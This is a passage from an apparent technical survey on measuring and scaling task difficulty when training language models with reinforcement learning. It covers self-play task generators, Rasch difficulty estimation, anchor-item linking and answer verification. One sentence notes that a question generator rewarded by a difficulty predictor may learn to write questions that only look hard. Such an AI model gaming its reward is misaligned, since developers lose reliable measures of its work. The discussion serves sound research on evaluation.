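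Larger models gained less. A 3-billion-parameter model improved by only 4.5 points in three rounds, although it was still improving after five, while the smaller models levelled off after about three. A model can therefore plateau even when it writes its own tasks.

The two studies disagree about whether one set of weights can fill both roles. Sharing weights lowered the Tool-R0 average to 30.4%, whereas Jiang and colleagues share them and think each role helps the other. Their two roles have more in common than Tool-R0's, since both write equations and programs.

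### Newly published problems

Developers can also collect new problems written by people. A model is less likely to have seen a recent problem, so its pass rate is better evidence of whether it can solve that kind of problem. In *Scaling Data Difficulty*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2026) assembled 13,300 programming-contest problems, favouring recent and difficult ones, and compared them with DeepCoder, a widely used training set.

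They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each set and tested it on LiveCodeBench problems published after the model's training cutoff. The model trained on the new set scored 2.0 points higher with GRPO and 4.4 points higher with DAPO. It also earned lower rewards during training, which suggests that the new problems were harder for it.

Difficulty may not explain the whole advantage. Li and colleagues also repaired problem descriptions, improved the test cases and rewrote most instructions into LiveCodeBench's format. A model trained on these problems could score higher partly because it had practised the test's format.

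### Estimating difficulty from a task's text

New tasks have no history of pass rates. To avoid running a model on every problem, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each one from 1 to 5 on five aspects, with most of the weight on the algorithm and its implementation. They averaged three ratings per problem. They then had a small model attempt a sample of LiveCodeBench problems four times each, and set the cutoffs between easy, medium and hard so that the predicted share of problems in each group matched the measured share.

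The shares can match even when problems are in the wrong categories, so the filtering results are better evidence. Removing the lowest-rated problems cut the set by 30% and removed more than 65% of the easy ones. GPT-4o's ratings can therefore make a large pool harder on average, although about a third of the easy problems remained. Results could be worse on new problems, because this test used the same benchmark as the calibration.

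Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, trained a model to predict a question's Rasch difficulty from its text. They chose the parameters that best explained the recorded answers of language models, rather than estimating each question's difficulty separately. Their full dataset covers 172 language models and 217,268 questions. The predictor can estimate the difficulty of a new question before any language model has attempted it.

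Truong and colleagues report that predicting difficulty from text works about as well as ordinary calibration, at a much lower cost. A Rasch model fitted to real answers gave a correct held-out response a higher probability than a wrong one 83% of the time, which is a rough upper limit for a Rasch model that uses difficulties predicted from text. Other text-based estimates, including the rubric difficulties in RRT and GPT-4o's ratings in the AdaRFT study, have been only weakly or moderately accurate.

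Truong and colleagues also trained a language model to write questions of a chosen difficulty. Its reward is higher the closer the predicted difficulty is to the target:

reward = −|predicted difficulty − target difficulty|

A developer could use such a generator to request tasks at the policy's current level. But the reward depends entirely on the predictor, so the generator may learn to write questions that only look hard. The formula also doesn't check whether a question has a correct answer. The developer would still need a verifier and some rollouts to confirm the difficulty.

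### Putting new tasks on an old scale

These methods measure difficulty on different scales, and even RLVE's levels aren't comparable between environments. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) defines one of its hard sets as problems that a particular 32-billion-parameter model solves less than 19% of the time, but a stronger model might solve them easily. Labels based on the current policy's pass rate change as the policy changes.

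Suppose a policy used to solve 73% of its old tasks and now solves 50% of a new batch. In the Rasch model, the new tasks could be one unit harder, or the policy could have become one unit weaker.

Testers separate these explanations with anchor items, which are questions that appear in both the old and new tests. In a process called linking, they hold the anchors' difficulties fixed, use them to estimate current ability, and then calculate the difficulty of the new questions. If the old tasks have a difficulty of 0, the policy's ability was 1 when it solved 73% of them. The table shows how to interpret its current pass rate on a set of these old tasks.

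| Pass rate on anchors | Current ability | Difficulty of new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 (the policy is weaker) |
| 73% | 1 | 1 (the tasks are harder) |
| 88% | 2 | 2 (the policy is stronger and the tasks are much harder) |

Fifty anchor tasks with eight rollouts each would estimate the policy's ability with a standard error of about 0.11 at a pass rate of 73%. At 95% the error would double to 0.23, so mastered tasks make poor anchors. The policy also mustn't train on the anchors, because practice would make them easier for it, which would inflate the ability estimate and make the new tasks seem harder than they are.

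*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) applies this idea to language models in a method called Dynamic Boundary Evaluation. The method covers four kinds of behaviour, including refusing harmful requests and following detailed instructions. Nine reference models attempted each question 40 times, and their results gave Rasch difficulties for 183 to 416 anchor questions per behaviour. A new model answers some of these anchor questions, whose difficulties stay fixed.

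If the new model is outside the reference models' range, the software searches for questions that the new model passes about half the time. The software makes questions harder by adding elements such as role-play or a length limit. The nine reference models then attempt the new questions. Their abilities are already known, so their pass rates can be used to place the new questions on the old scale.

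The scale was fairly stable within the original range. When Wang and colleagues left out one reference model at a time, the order of the difficulties hardly changed (rank correlations of at least 0.978), and the typical difficulty moved by about 0.1 units. The scale was less reliable when extended beyond that range. The reference models scored between −0.76 and 1.05 on refusing harmful requests, while Falcon-H1R-7B, an outside model, scored 3.60 on the full set of anchors and 4.91 on the adaptive selection. Adding 47 new questions brought these estimates to 3.28 and 3.12, but the two estimates for another model, phi-4, stayed more than half a unit apart.

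This method is also less reliable for questions that are hard for all the reference models. Under the Rasch model, the strongest of the nine would pass a question of difficulty 3.3 only about 10% of the time, or four times in 40 attempts, and the others even less often. The estimated difficulty would therefore depend on a few successes.

None of the training methods in this section uses anchors to link new tasks to old ones. Zeng and colleagues need them least, because a level in one of their environments means the same thing throughout training. If a policy keeps a 90% pass rate while the sorting level rises, it must have become better at sorting. Jiang and colleagues remeasure the pass rates of the stored problems they reuse, but the model also trains on those problems, which makes them unreliable as anchors. A developer could add anchors to either self-play method by setting aside a few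 dozen tasks that the model solves about half the time and testing the model on them every round.

### Harder or just longer?

Even a well-measured increase in difficulty may not require a new skill. Suppose a policy performs each step of a calculation correctly 99% of the time, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong. It solves a 10-step problem about 90% of the time and a 70-step problem about 49% of the time. The longer problem is harder in item response theory, but it uses the same skill.

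Training on longer problems can still be useful. If the policy raises its accuracy per step to 99.5%, its pass rate rises from 90% to 95% on the short problem and from 49% to 70% on the long one. Longer problems reveal mistakes that have become rare on short ones. But they take more computation, and some failures may occur only because the policy reached its length limit, as happened in A-RSI.

Developers need to test on other kinds of tasks to find out whether training has taught something more general. Zeng and colleagues tested on 50 environments that they kept out of training. Accuracy on these rose as they increased the number of training environments from 1 to 4, 16 and 256. A single environment can already generate unlimited problems of increasing difficulty, so the improvement must have come from the variety of environments.

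Proposers can also produce repetitive tasks. Acikgoz and colleagues note that a model given only general instructions keeps producing a few familiar patterns, so their software randomly chooses the subject, number of tools and number of calls for each task. Jiang and colleagues limit how many stored problems can have the same structure, and found that 300 stored problems were more varied in wording than 300 from an existing training set.

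However, problems with different wording can still be similar. Jiang and colleagues' examples from the fifth, tenth and fifteenth rounds are about delivery routes, a city event and a hackathon, but all three ask the solver to choose amounts for eight or nine categories, with limits on groups of categories. Three examples can't show how common such similarity is, but a pass rate near 50% wouldn't reveal it.

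### Checking the answers to hard tasks

The harder a task is, the less a developer can rely on a model to confirm its answer. Acikgoz and colleagues keep a generated task only if enough of the solver's attempts agree with the generator's answer. Like Reflection's agreement check, this favours easier tasks and can miss a shared misconception. That is a particular risk here because the generator and solver started from the same weights. In Jiang and colleagues' method, Gurobi guarantees that the answer to the equations is correct but can't check whether the story describes those equations correctly.

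Selecting for low pass rates concentrates faulty tasks, as retiring solved tasks does. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) describes removing problems that strong models never solve, a remedy similar to Reflection's. This filter also removes any sound problems that are too hard for those models.

Some environments avoid the problem by starting from the answer. To make a Sudoku puzzle, Zeng and colleagues' software fills in a valid grid and then erases some numbers. To make a puzzle about finding a route through a network, it first chooses a route and then adds other connections. The verifier only has to check an answer against the rules, so it stays reliable even when no model can solve the puzzle. But this works only for skills that developers can turn into puzzles of this kind.
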